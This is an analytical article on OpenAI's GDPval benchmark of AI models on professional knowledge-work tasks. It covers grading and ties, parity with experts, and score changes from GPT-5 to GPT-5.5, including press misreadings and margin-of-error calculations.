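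Gizmodo also reported that Claude's score varied widely by occupation, from 81% for counter and rental clerks and 76% for shipping clerks to 17% for industrial engineers and for film and video editors, and 2% for audio and video technicians. The last figure is about one success in 45 comparisons, and samples this small make the exact ranking unreliable. Still, Transformer's summary that Claude came very close to human performance in nearly all sectors was too generous, because every model scored low in some sectors.

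### Objections to the method

In its announcement, OpenAI said the graders did not know which work came from AI. Colvin repeated this but left out the paper's caveat that a model's style might give it away. The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs were another clue, and a grader who saw several of them could easily have learned to recognize it.

The researchers could reasonably reply that rewriting the deliverables in a neutral style would have changed the work they wanted to test. They could still have measured the problem by asking graders to guess, after each verdict, which deliverable was the AI's, but the paper reports no such check. If models had scored about the same whether or not the grader guessed correctly, the objection would have been much weaker.

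The objection about formatting is more serious, because it applies to most of the test. The Decoder noted that PDFs, Excel files and a mixed category of other formats make up more than 80% of the deliverables. If good layout can hide weak content, GDPval could give high scores to workslop.

Graders spent over an hour on each comparison, long enough to check much of the content, and they also marked models down for formatting, GPT-5 in particular. An attractive layout might still have concealed errors in the comparisons GPT-5 won, and the paper reports no second review of those. Other experts did review GPT-5's losses, and they reversed the verdict in 23% of the ratings. That figure can't justify raising GPT-5's score, since a second review would presumably have overturned some of its wins too.

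Transformer questioned whether the tasks represent the occupations. A recreation worker who runs a camp might write tasks about activities and equipment rentals, while one at a community centre spends more time on schedules and paperwork. Patwardhan and colleagues had several experts write tasks for each occupation, and they say the full set covers most of the "work activities" that O*NET lists for that occupation. But these are broad headings, such as getting information, so a few tasks can cover most of them. Only five tasks per occupation were published, so Transformer's doubt seems justified for single occupations, though less so for the average over all 44.

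Several critics also objected that the model gets everything it needs in the request. OpenAI had raised this itself, with the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. Tangermann exaggerated the admission by reporting that real tasks are "rarely" clearly defined by a request and files, when OpenAI had written that they "aren't always".

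The objection is right about what a high score means, and GPT-5's poorer work on shortened requests supports it. The score is still useful, though, because people often define work before they delegate it. Brand and Burnham, who reviewed GDPval for Epoch AI in 2026, concluded that high scores would point to professionals delegating tasks to AI instead of doing them by hand, as had already happened in programming, but not to full automation.

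Transformer wrote that models appeared to do worse in occupations that require building relationships over time or working out what a client really wants. Models may do worse at those jobs in practice, but GDPval has no tasks that test these skills, so low scores in such occupations must have other causes.

### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI designed the test, recruited the experts, ran the models and published the scores, and it was selling some of those models. Gizmodo presented GDPval as an attempt to show that AI was useful at work when other studies were casting doubt on its usefulness. Tangermann called GDPval one of OpenAI's most straightforward attempts to justify the financial viability of its models.

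There is good evidence that OpenAI did not rig the comparison against its rivals. Its announcement named a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, as the best, and it had run Claude in Anthropic's own app to get the best possible work from it. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues added that the experts' pay did not depend on how the models did.

Claude's victory is weaker evidence that the comparison between AI and people was fair. OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit if models look nearly as good as professionals, so the result doesn't rule out a bias in favour of AI in general. Such a bias could arise without dishonesty, through ordinary design choices such as writing complete requests or leaving out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge. OpenAI disclosed these choices and published the gold subset, so outsiders can judge the tasks. They have much less information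 about the grading, because the release the paper describes doesn't include the graders' verdicts.

### What changed in the conference paper

ICLR accepted the paper for its 2026 conference, and the conference version is more modest than the one from October 2025. Besides correcting "just over half" to "just under half", Patwardhan and colleagues made these changes:

| Passage | October 2025 | Conference version |
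|---|---|---|
| What GDPval evaluates, in the abstract | "economically valuable tasks" | "economically valuable digital knowledge-work tasks" |
| First limitation in the list | Small number of occupations and tasks | Restriction to self-contained knowledge work |
| Warning that text tasks differ from tasks in other formats | Footnote | Main text |
| Automated grader, in the conclusion | "an automated grader" | "an experimental automated grader" |
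| Misuse of the results | No ethics statement | Warning about claims of job replacement |

The new wording in the abstract is the most useful change, since many people read only the abstract. The earlier wording could have included plumbing or surgery, although the October version stated further down that GDPval excludes manual work. The abstract on the conference website has "knowledge-work tasks", without "digital".

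In the ethics statement, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that others could use the results for "premature claims about job replacement" or to single out roles for automation without context. They say the findings are not meant to inform decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay. The warning seems like a response to the September headlines, but they don't say what prompted it, and ICLR encourages all authors to include an ethics statement. It is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI introduced the test, as a way to ground discussion of AI's effect on society in evidence. Executives who followed Colvin's advice to study the paper were probably thinking about staffing.

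## December 2025: GPT-5.2 passes parity

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, eleven weeks after the launch of GDPval. It reported that graders rated the output of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version for complex work, as better than or as good as the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons. GPT-5, released in August, had scored 38.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower and more expensive version, reached 74.1%. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as "our first model that performs at or above a human expert level" and said it did the tasks more than 11 times as fast as professionals.

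GDPval had also become more important to OpenAI's marketing. The company put it first in its table of results, ahead of tests of programming, science and mathematics. In an appendix, OpenAI gave all three measures for the new models and GPT-5. The shares of ties and losses in the last two rows can be calculated from those measures.

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
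| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| No-ties rate | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Ties (calculated) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses (calculated) | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |

### Wins, ties and losses

GPT-5.2 Thinking's headline score is 32.1 points higher than GPT-5's, but only 14.3 of those points come from clear wins. The other 17.8 come from ties, which rose from 3.3% to 21.1% of comparisons.

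More ties also raise the wins-or-ties score needed for parity. At this tie rate, a model level with the experts would score 60.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking still scored about ten points above that. It won 49.8% of its comparisons and lost 29.1%, or roughly five wins for every three losses. GPT-5 was about 13 points below its own parity level.

Chance is a poor explanation for a lead of this size. OpenAI didn't state how many comparisons the score rests on. But suppose that it used the 220 tasks of the gold subset again, and that each task contributed only one independent verdict. The 95% margin of error on the 20.7-point difference between wins and losses would then be about 11 points, so wins would still be clearly ahead. (This margin covers only random error, not any preference that most graders share.)

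The two new models also differ more than the headline measure suggests. Pro is only 3.2 points ahead of Thinking on wins or ties, but 10.2 points ahead on clear wins, so its advantage came mostly from winning comparisons that Thinking would have tied. Someone who just needs work of professional standard would gain little from Pro, which costs 12 times as much per token through OpenAI's API, but someone who wants work better than a professional's would gain more.

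### The unexplained rise in ties

OpenAI published no explanation for the sixfold rise in ties. There are several possible ones, and none fits the numbers perfectly.

Similar quality alone doesn't seem to explain the increase in ties, though it is the simplest explanation. GPT-5 was 13 points below parity and GPT-5.2 Thinking was ten points above it, so on average the two were about equally far from the experts. If closeness were all that mattered, they should have tied about equally often.

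GPT-5's formatting errors may partly explain why graders so rarely called a tie. A grader who opened a PDF full of black squares had an easy reason to prefer the expert's version. Without such errors, more pairs would have had no obvious difference, and some of GPT-5's losses would have been ties. The errors don't explain why ties were also rare when GPT-5's files were fine.

Some ties may also have come from tasks where, as Brand and Burnham point out, the expert's deliverable left little room for improvement. A stronger model should tie on those tasks too, but Pro tied less often than Thinking and won more often. At least a third of Thinking's ties therefore probably came from tasks where better work was possible.

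OpenAI may also have changed the grading, for example by using different graders or making a tie easier to choose. There is no direct evidence of this. If it did, GPT-5 would have tied more often under the December rules, and its 38.8% would be too low for a fair comparison with 70.9%.

The no-ties rate is the safest measure for comparing the two dates because it depends much less on how readily graders call a tie. It rose 23.9 points, from 37.1% to 61.0%, which is about a quarter less than the headline gain but still a very large improvement for four months. OpenAI's models had taken 15 months, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, to gain 26.4 points on wins or ties.

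### What else changed

The two scores also come from different setups. OpenAI said in its announcement that GPT-5.2 Thinking has new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacks. It didn't list them, but it advertised new spreadsheet and presentation features. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reprints a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counted the ability to "output polished files" among the model's new abilities. Altman added that GPT-5.2 felt like the biggest upgrade in a long time even without this ability.

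Better document tools could have helped a lot, since formatting was one of GPT-5's main weaknesses. They might raise the score of a model whose analysis and writing hadn't improved. Whether a higher score comes from the model or the tools matters to anyone who uses GDPval to track how fast models are improving, though not to a customer who wants a finished slide deck.

OpenAI also changed the reasoning effort. It ran GPT-5.2 Thinking at "heavy", the maximum available in ChatGPT Pro, its top subscription for individuals, whereas it had run GPT-5 at "high". OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score for GPT-5.2 at lower effort, so it is unclear how well the model would do at the settings most people use. It also cautioned that it had run the tests in a research environment, whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

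In the September experiments, better instructions and scaffolding raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points, and higher effort raised it by up to 6.1. If new tools and extra effort had the same effects in December, they would explain about a third of the 32.1 points, and the model itself would have to explain most of the rest. This is only a guess, because tools built for making documents could raise the win rate more than a set of instructions does.

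OpenAI also left GPT-5.1, released in November, out of the GDPval comparison. It compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 on almost every other test, but in the GDPval row the GPT-5.1 column contains GPT-5's score, labelled as such in brackets. The gain therefore covers two releases and four months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* mistakenly described it as a jump of over 80% "in just a month".

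In an internal OpenAI test on spreadsheet models of the kind that junior investment bankers build, GPT-5.1 averaged 59.1%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 68.4% and GPT-5.2 Pro 71.7%. GPT-5.2 Thinking thus gained 9.3 points over GPT-5.1. If its gain on GDPval was similar, most of the improvement since August had already happened by November. But the banking test covers one narrow kind of work and is scored differently, so it can't replace the missing GDPval score.

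It is also unknown whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on tasks that resemble GDPval's. The company had reported in September that further training of an experimental GPT-5 raised its GDPval score. It clearly wanted GPT-5.2 to be good at office work, since it introduced the model as better at creating spreadsheets and building presentations. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, declined to answer questions about the exact training methods but said the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining, the initial stage of creating a model.

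A breakdown of the new scores by file type would have helped to separate these causes. Large gains on slide decks and spreadsheets with little change on plain text would suggest tools and formatting, while similar gains on every type would suggest a generally better model. OpenAI published such a breakdown in September, but its December announcement has only overall scores.

### Which model was first

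The Decoder used the subheading "First model to reach expert-level performance on knowledge work", but OpenAI had claimed only "our first model". The difference matters because Google and Anthropic had released strong models in November. According to Kahn, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3% on GDPval, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.6%.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI left its competitors out of the announcement and shared comparisons with them only at a press briefing, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* reported. The "code red" in the headline was an internal alarm that Altman declared after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's own table of results has a dash in place of Gemini's GDPval score.

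Whether either rival had passed parity depends on how often it tied, and Kahn reports only the combined share of wins and ties. That share is still enough to calculate how rare ties must have been for each model to have won more comparisons than it lost. The November release dates below come from TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025).

| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Losses | Past parity if ties were below |
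|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24 | 59.6% | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 11 | 70.9% | 29.1% | 41.8% (actual: 21.1%) |

If the November models tied as rarely as GPT-5, both had passed parity, and Gemini 3 Pro did so first. If they tied as often as GPT-5.2 Pro, only Claude had passed it. If they tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking, neither had, although Claude would have been less than a point short, well within the margin of error.

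The higher tie rates seem more likely, at least if OpenAI graded Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at around the same time as GPT-5.2. In that case, Claude Opus 4.5 was roughly level with the experts and Gemini 3 Pro was somewhat behind them. Claude Opus 4.5 may well have passed parity 17 days before GPT-5.2 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 Thinking is the first model known to have done so, because its wins and losses are public and its lead is large.

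OpenAI's researchers use a more generous standard. Patwardhan and colleagues write on their conference poster that several models are above "the 50% parity line" in the updated results, with the best at roughly 74%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had both passed that line, which ignores the effect of ties, before GPT-5.2 came out. GPT-5.1, which is slightly older than both, may have passed it too, but it has no published score. OpenAI's phrase "our first model" implies that GPT-5.1 either fell short or was never tested.

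Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had gained 12 points in less than four months, between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. OpenAI gained far more over a similar period, but it started nearly nine points lower and had obvious formatting errors to fix.

### How people read the score

Ethan Mollick, who had predicted in the autumn that the next generation of models would beat the experts, called the result "a very big deal". He also wrote, incorrectly, that GPT-5.2 wins 71% of the time; that figure includes ties. Aman Arora (2025) made the same mistake in a blog post on GDPval, and Mowshowitz described the score as how often judges preferred the AI's output. Graders actually preferred GPT-5.2 Thinking's output in just under half of the comparisons.

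OpenAI was more careful about ties but exaggerated in other ways. It wrote that the model beats or ties "top industry professionals". It had selected its experts with some care, but required only four years of experience. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, wrote that the model beats or ties experts on 70.9% of "common professional tasks". But 70.9% is a share of comparisons, not tasks, and GDPval leaves out many common tasks.

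OpenAI quoted one of its graders, who saw an "exciting and noticeable leap in output quality" and thought the work could have come from a professional company with staff. The grader praised the layout and advice but found some minor errors. OpenAI said the comment came from a review of an especially good output, so the comment doesn't describe typical work.

Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5.2 was "not the step change that is implied by its headline benchmarks". He mentioned the noise in the grading and the missing GPT-5.1 score. He also suggested that models were on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, where a little extra help puts them above the human remarkably often.

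A win rate shows how often the model's work is better, but not by how much. If a model loses many comparisons narrowly, a modest improvement can reverse a large share of them. GPT-5 seems to have had many narrow losses, since the experts who reviewed a sample of its losses mostly rated the work acceptable or better. The rise from 38.8% to 70.9% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2's work was nearly twice as good. But a modest improvement can still matter a great deal to an employer if it takes the work from slightly too weak to usable.

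Mowshowitz quoted users who had mixed experiences with the kind of work GDPval tests. One asked for an Excel model of a transaction and got a "very compelling first draft" after 25 minutes. Another found the documents "still not actually good", but much closer than before and better than those from Claude or Gemini. A third asked GPT-5.2 Pro for a business presentation and got an error message after nearly an hour. These three anecdotes are compatible with a model that beats or ties an expert in most comparisons but loses more than a quarter of them.

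Constellation Research's *OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 its most advanced model for work* suggested that OpenAI was turning to tests based on real-world tasks because it was tired of losing corporate customers to Claude. Kahn also described Claude as especially popular with businesses. Simo denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct response to Gemini 3 Pro and said OpenAI had been building it for many months.

### Complaints about missing outside checks

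Buntz (2025) warned in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up* that GDPval was OpenAI's own benchmark and that nobody had independently validated it. In a post that Mowshowitz reprinted, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called GDPval "kinda fake", though he admitted he had not looked into it closely. He was waiting for results from the evaluation group METR or from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects.

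Adam Karvonen based his criticism on his experience in manufacturing, the one field in the test he said he knew. He said Claude had been "completely awful" at the tasks he gave it, although GDPval put it near parity at 47%. That figure matches Claude Opus 4.1's overall score from September. The model's score for industrial engineers was 17%, much closer to what Karvonen saw. His complaint is therefore a better argument against applying the overall score to a particular job than against the test itself.

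Peer review doesn't provide an outside check either. The headline results in the conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues end with Claude Opus 4.1, and its abstract still describes the best models as "approaching" experts. The researchers added the newer results only to their poster.

Arora tried to re-run some of the tasks and explained why outsiders couldn't reproduce OpenAI's scores. OpenAI had released only 220 of the 1,320 tasks and only parts of its scaffolding. The missing tasks matter less than Arora suggests, because the paper's win rates come from the 220 public ones. Grading is a larger obstacle, because a proper replication would need the experts' deliverables and professionals from 44 occupations, each spending more than an hour on every comparison.

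So Arora ran a smaller test. He built a simple set of tools, randomly selected 25 tasks that required PDF, Excel or Word files, and ran some of them with GPT-5.2 and several other systems. One task was to write a guide teaching call-centre staff to recognize financial exploitation of elderly customers. Arora found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, both produced detailed guides with practical scripts. On another task, a weekly schedule for property managers, he judged GPT-5.2 the clear winner.

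Arora knew which model had produced each file and had no expert's work for comparison, so his results can't confirm or refute the 70.9%. They offer a little evidence about tools, because GPT-5.2 made good documents without the new features in ChatGPT. Mowshowitz pointed to a larger outside test by Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's graders had put it 11 points ahead.

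## March and April 2026: scores above 80% and smaller gains

OpenAI's best GDPval score rose to 83.0% with GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, and to 84.9% with GPT-5.5 on April 23. The first score was 12.1 points higher than that of GPT-5.2 Thinking 12 weeks earlier. The second gain, seven weeks later, was only 1.9 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also has scores for two rival models, which the company had left out when it announced GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

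| Model | Company | Wins or ties | Losses (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 67.3% | 32.7% |

All six models almost certainly beat the experts more often than they lost to them. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did so unless more than 34.6% of its comparisons were ties, and the highest share of ties OpenAI has published is 21.1%.

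Anthropic had gained the most since late 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.7 points higher than Opus 4.5, which scored 59.6% in OpenAI's December figures. OpenAI and Google each gained 14.0 points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank from 11.3 points to 4.6.

### No gain in February

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, came out on February 5 and scored 70.9%, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI ran the model with "custom skills similar to those used for our previous GDPval results" (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of job, such as making a slide deck. So GPT-5.2 presumably had skills too, although in December OpenAI mentioned only new tools in ChatGPT.

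GPT-5.3-Codex also averaged 79.3% on OpenAI's internal investment banking tasks, 10.9 points more than GPT-5.2, although its GDPval score was no higher. The banking score is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's GDPval score, including GPT-5.1's, which OpenAI never published.

### Where GPT-5.4's 12 points came from

Some of the gain may come from a higher effort setting. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" and compared it with GPT-5.2 at "heavy", which it described as slightly lower. In February it had labelled the same GPT-5.2 score "high". The difference in effort probably explains only a few points, because GPT-5 gained at most 6.1 points from higher effort in the September experiments, and GPT-5.3-Codex ran at xhigh without beating GPT-5.2. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at xhigh on most other tests but did not publish a GDPval score at that setting, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

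Better-looking files probably helped more. OpenAI had put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. In a separate test, human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time, which OpenAI attributes to stronger aesthetics, more visual variety and better use of generated images. GDPval's graders also take appearance into account.

There is some evidence that the content also improved. The banking score rose from 68.4% to 87.3%. On a set of prompts where users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's.

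### Clear wins disappear from the tables

OpenAI's December tables had rows for clear wins and the no-ties rate, but the tables for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have neither. Readers evidently got some of these figures anyway, perhaps from a chart. pv-ai-ops' *GPT-5.4 Technical Evaluation Report Assessing the Shift Toward Autonomic Digital Employees* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 a clear-win rate of 69.2%. In *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the score fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 if ties count as half a win, a calculation that requires each model's tie rate.

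If the 69.2% figure for clear wins is correct, GPT-5.4 tied in 13.8% of comparisons and had a no-ties rate of about 76%. Its clear-win rate would then be 19.4 points higher than GPT-5.2's, compared with a gain of 12.1 points on the headline measure. The headline gain would therefore have understated the improvement in March, after overstating it in December, when many losses turned into ties.

On the same figures, GPT-5.5 would score lower than GPT-5.4 with half-credit for ties if it tied in more than 17.6% of comparisons and won fewer than 67.3%. It would then have lost less often than GPT-5.4 but also won less often. This calculation relies on a clear-win rate from a secondary source, so it is only a reason to be careful with the claim that GPT-5.5 did better.

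### Why the Pro versions scored lower

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.0 point lower than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.5. That is odd because OpenAI sells Pro for the hardest work and charges 12 times the standard model's price per token for GPT-5.4 Pro and six times for GPT-5.5 Pro. In December, Pro scored 3.2 points higher than the standard model. OpenAI did not explain the reversal.

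Outside GDPval, GPT-5.4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 38.0% to 27.1% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and by 89.3% to 82.7% on BrowseComp, which tests web research. It might have been worse at producing office files, since it also scored lower on the banking tasks, at 83.6% against 87.3%. But GPT-5.5 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on those tasks and still trailed it on GDPval by a wider margin than GPT-5.4 Pro trailed GPT-5.4.

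The choice of measure is a more plausible explanation for the later Pro versions' lower wins-or-ties scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's advantage had come mostly from clear wins. If the later Pro versions also won more and tied less, they could have been the better models despite their lower scores. Chance is the other plausible explanation, at least for the 1.0-point gap.

### Is 84.9% better than 83.0%?

The possible effect of chance on these results depends on the number of comparisons, which OpenAI didn't publish for these models. The calculation below assumes OpenAI kept the September design of 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each of the 220 tasks.

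The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score. For a share p based on n independent verdicts, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.849 and n = 1,980, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. This is the lower bound because it treats the nine verdicts on each task as independent. If all nine always agree, n is effectively 220, and the standard error reaches its upper bound of 2.4 points.

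Between these extremes, the standard error depends on r, the correlation between two verdicts on the same task:

√(p(1 − p)(1 + 8r) / 1,980),

which gives the lower bound for r = 0 and the upper bound for r = 1. The September results allow a rough guess at r, because the graders' 71% agreement was about 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Taking r as 0.38 gives a standard error of 1.6 points. This is probably a little high, since verdicts on different attempts at a task should be less closely related than verdicts on the same attempt.

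The gap between two models' scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone, because both scores contain errors. The table shows the 95% margins for the most interesting gaps under the two extreme assumptions.

| Comparison | Gap | Margin if verdicts are independent | Margin if all nine on a task agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.2 Thinking | 12.1 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
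| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 over Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0 | 2.7 | 8.1 |

GPT-5.4's gain over GPT-5.2 and Claude's lead over Gemini are too large to be due to chance under either assumption. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is within both margins of error. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is borderline, because the margin would be 4.7 points with r = 0.38.

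These margins are calculated as if the two models' errors were unrelated. Both models did the same tasks, so some of the random variation cancels out and the real margins are probably smaller. OpenAI hasn't published the results for individual tasks needed to work out how much smaller. On the headline measure, GPT-5.5 is still more likely to be better than GPT-5.4 than worse, but the evidence is weak.

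OpenAI may also have used fewer comparisons than in September, which would widen every margin of error. According to Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 one week before GPT-5.5. The September design requires 45 comparisons per model for each occupation, and each comparison takes more than an hour. With three graders per occupation, each grader would have had to fit at least 15 hours of work on Claude alone into that week, which is possible but tight.

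In March and April, OpenAI again didn't say who did the grading. It said in September 2025 that it did not use its automated grader to replace experts, and nothing in the later announcements suggests a change.

### Disagreement between graders near the top

More comparisons would reduce random error, but graders would still disagree about which deliverable is better. This disagreement matters more as scores rise, because mistaken verdicts make up a growing share of a model's losses.

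In a simple model, grader errors lower the maximum score and make gains look smaller. The model assumes that one deliverable in each pair is better, that graders can't call a tie, and that each grader independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two graders then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree 29% of the time, as in September, e is about 18%. An AI model whose work was better on every task would then score only 82%, and one whose work was better on 90% of tasks would score 76%, so a real gain of ten points would raise the score by about six and a half. GPT-5.4's no-ties rate was also about 76%, if the clear-win figure is right, so GPT-5.4 may have been closer to the top of the scale than its score indicates.

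The second review of GPT-5's losses also suggests caution about small differences in score. New experts preferred the model's work in 23% of the ratings in that review. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, and if new experts reversed the same share of those losses, its loss rate would fall by 3.5 percentage points, nearly twice its lead over GPT-5.4.

But neither calculation can be used to correct the scores. Experts would presumably reverse some of GPT-5.5's successes too, and because it has many more successes than losses, reversing just 4% of them would cancel the 3.5 points. The rate of disagreement may also have changed since September. A second expert would confirm most of GPT-5.5's remaining losses if they are mostly real failures, but would reverse more than 23% if they are mostly close calls between two good deliverables. OpenAI has not published a second review of any model after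 GPT-5.

Mowshowitz thought GDPval was nearly saturated and suspected that the remaining gap came from close calls. He described it as "largely about noise and quirky preferences", since taste varies a lot between human judges.

Other tests suggest that saturation may not fully explain the small gain. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on OfficeQA Pro, a test of answering questions from documents, rose only from 53.2% to 54.1%, despite plenty of room to improve. The score on FinanceAgent, a test of financial research, rose from 56.0% to 60.0%, while the score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from 27.1% to 35.4%. GPT-5.5 may have improved less at office work than at mathematics. OpenAI also advertised it as able to handle "a messy, multi-part task", but GDPval's tasks are well specified, so any progress on messy tasks would barely affect its GDPval score.

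### How the press and analysts read the scores

Some reports misstated the results slightly. *OpenAI Reclaims Benchmark Lead With GPT-5.4 Release* reports that GPT-5.4 matched or outperformed professionals in 83% of tasks, but the figure is a share of comparisons. *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price*, in the newsletter The Batch, attributes the 83% to GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 82.0%. Blockchain News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results* reported that Ethan Mollick used 82% in a time-saving estimate for GPT-5.4.

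Several writers focused more on which models OpenAI had chosen to compare. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) objected that OpenAI had measured GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 and not the more recent GPT-5.3. This makes no difference for GDPval, because OpenAI's table included GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored the same as GPT-5.2. The lack of rival models was a bigger gap, because OpenAI called 83.0% "a new state of the art" without giving a score for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

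The Next Web also contrasted GDPval with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor in which agents carry out long tasks from banking, consulting and law in simulated workplaces. GPT-5.4 also scored highest on that test. But when Mercor introduced it in January, the best models completed fewer than 25% of the tasks on the first attempt, and about 40% with eight attempts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, compared the models to "an intern that gets it right a quarter of the time".

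The two results are compatible. A model succeeds on GDPval if a grader likes its deliverable at least as much as the expert's, even if both have faults, but it succeeds on APEX-Agents only if it completes the task. This difference is a good reason not to read 83% as the share of professional work that GPT-5.4 would get right.

In April, Heise described GPT-5.5's lead on GDPval as slight. It also complained that OpenAI's tables had no values for competing models on several benchmarks, and called for independent tests. GDPval did have a score for every model, as did only three of the other eight rows in the main table. OpenAI gave the effort setting for its own models, but didn't say what settings or tools it had used to run Claude and Gemini on GDPval.

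Mowshowitz also relayed an observation by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had "kind of buried" SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test on which GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. The main table omitted that result but listed GDPval, where GPT-5.5 led, near the top. But SemiAnalysis's review of the spring releases, *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), described GPT-5.5 as "materially better at some tasks than all other models".

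The Batch wrote that GPT-5.4 ranked highest on OpenAI's own benchmarks "as you would expect". Claude's first place in September shows that OpenAI's models don't automatically win on GDPval, but by 2026 the company had had months to improve them on this kind of work. In *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade*, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI was treating high scores on its internal benchmarks as success in itself, not just something to boast about. He still thought GPT-5.4 was a very good model, and he advised trying it alongside Claude Opus 4.6 because benchmarks had "never been less useful" for telling which top model was best.

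Some outside evidence also went against OpenAI's ranking. Another article in The Batch, *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, found GPT-5.5 generally ahead on objective benchmarks but behind competitors on subjective evaluations. OpenAI ranked GPT-5.5 first on GDPval, which is partly subjective. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had also ranked GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 was ahead on GDPval-AA, the version run by Artificial Analysis.

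In Mowshowitz's view, a win rate against humans stops being a great metric once it reaches the 80s. Patwardhan and colleagues had already written in their paper that GDPval has no upper limit, because OpenAI could keep measuring by replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's presentations with GPT-5.2's in this way, but it kept the human experts as the baseline for GPT-5.5's GDPval score.

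## What the cost and speed comparisons show

When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, it announced that the best models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". This claim compares an expert's time and pay with only the time a model takes to produce a deliverable and the price of running it. Someone still has to check the model's work, and redo it if it isn't good enough. In an appendix to the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues added the time for both steps and found that an expert who tried GPT-5 first would work only 1.12 times as fast as one who did every task alone, saving about 11% of the time.

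OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the larger figures leave out human oversight, repeated attempts and the effort of fitting a model into a workplace. It still expected people to save time and money by giving a task to a model first, especially on the kinds of tasks models do well.

### From 90 times as fast to 1.12

The researchers estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes for an average task in the gold subset, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's deliverable takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The 404 minutes come from the experts' own estimates, while OpenAI's monitoring software recorded the 109 minutes graders took when they first judged a task. The paper's ratios imply that GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and cost 76 cents per deliverable.

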